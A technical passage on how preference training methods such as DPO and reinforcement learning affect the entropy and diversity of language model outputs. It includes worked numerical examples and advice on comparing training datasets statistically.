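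The optimal policy shows how strong the preference should be. Suppose the reward is a quality score $s(y)$ plus a bonus of $c$ for every nat of the response's NLL under the reference model. Then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1-c/\beta}\;e^{\,s(y)/\beta}.$$

With $c = \beta/2$, the policy weights responses by the square roots of their reference probabilities, so equally good responses with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 end up at 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. With $c = \beta$, the reference model no longer affects the policy, and only the quality score keeps it from writing gibberish. With $c > \beta$, responses that are rare under the reference model become more likely than common ones of the same quality.

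These limits are easy to reach when $\beta$ is small. For example, two equally good responses might have reference log-probabilities that differ by 10 nats, with $\beta = 0.1$. If labellers choose the rarer one 62% of the time, the optimal policy halves the gap to 5 nats, and at 73% the two become equally likely. A rule that always picks the rarer one has no finite optimum, so a trainer who uses such a rule should restrict it to responses above a quality threshold and stop training early.

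The choice of rarity measure determines which kind of variety increases. Responses with high total NLL are mostly long ones, so selecting for it will train the model to write longer responses. Selecting for high NLL per token favours odd wording. Response entropy would rise in both cases, even if the model kept making the same few points. A trainer who wants different ideas should instead sample several responses, group them by meaning, and prefer good responses from small groups. Semantic entropy is then the natural measure of success, but the evaluation should use a different inference model from the one that selected the pairs, because training may exploit that model's grouping errors.

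### Fresh responses and fixed datasets

The responses in a fixed dataset often come from other models or from an earlier checkpoint of the model being trained. Sampling new pairs from the current model during training gives rejected responses that the model might produce. Under the three-response model, this should reduce squeezing, and iterative DPO did lower the branching factor less than ordinary DPO did in the pipeline discussed earlier.

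Won and colleagues derive an ideal source of rejected responses that also favours fresh data. If the chosen responses come from the reference model and the target policy is $\pi^*$, DPO recovers the target when the rejected responses follow

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal distribution of rejected responses is close to the reference model's distribution. For three responses with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and target probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the ideal rejection probabilities are 0.62, 0.29 and 0.08. Very few of the rejected responses are ones that the reference model would hardly ever give. The result assumes enough data to cover all possible responses, so it can guide the choice of pairs but does not guarantee an effect on entropy.

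Refreshing the reference model at each round, by contrast, lowers entropy. Every round multiplies the odds of the preferred response, so two rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same optimum as one round at 0.05. With 60% agreement and two responses that start equally likely, the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.086 nats after one round and to 0.003 after two. Whether fresh data preserve variety may therefore depend on the number of rounds and on whether the reference model is refreshed.

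Reinforcement learning always uses fresh responses, yet it lowered diversity further in Olmo 3's Instruct line. On GSM8K it removed 37% of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss to the reward concentrating probability on the dominant correct strategy.

A trainer can also estimate entropy from the fresh responses collected for labelling, but only before any selection. After the trainer keeps only the best and worst of several responses, the average NLL of the remaining responses is no longer an unbiased estimate of entropy.

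### Comparing two datasets

Two datasets may move a model at different speeds, so a difference in entropy after the same number of steps may reflect how far the model moved, not just how the data changed it. A trainer can compare the datasets at equal distances by plotting entropy against the KL divergence from the reference model. The trainer can estimate both from the same fresh samples of the trained model's responses, because the average of $\log\pi(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over those samples is an unbiased estimate of the divergence.

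Repeated runs matter as much as prompts. Two runs on the same data can end with different entropies because of the order of the examples or other random choices. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between such runs, $k$ the number of runs per dataset, $n$ the number of prompts and $s$ the standard deviation across prompts of the measured difference between the two datasets' averages, the standard error of that difference is about

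$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{k}+\frac{s^2}{n}}.$$

With three runs per dataset and a standard deviation between runs ($\sigma_{\text{run}}$) of 3 nats, the standard error of the difference between two datasets is at least 2.4 nats, however many prompts the trainer uses. A single run per dataset gives no estimate of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, so even a precise paired difference could come from the random seed rather than the data.
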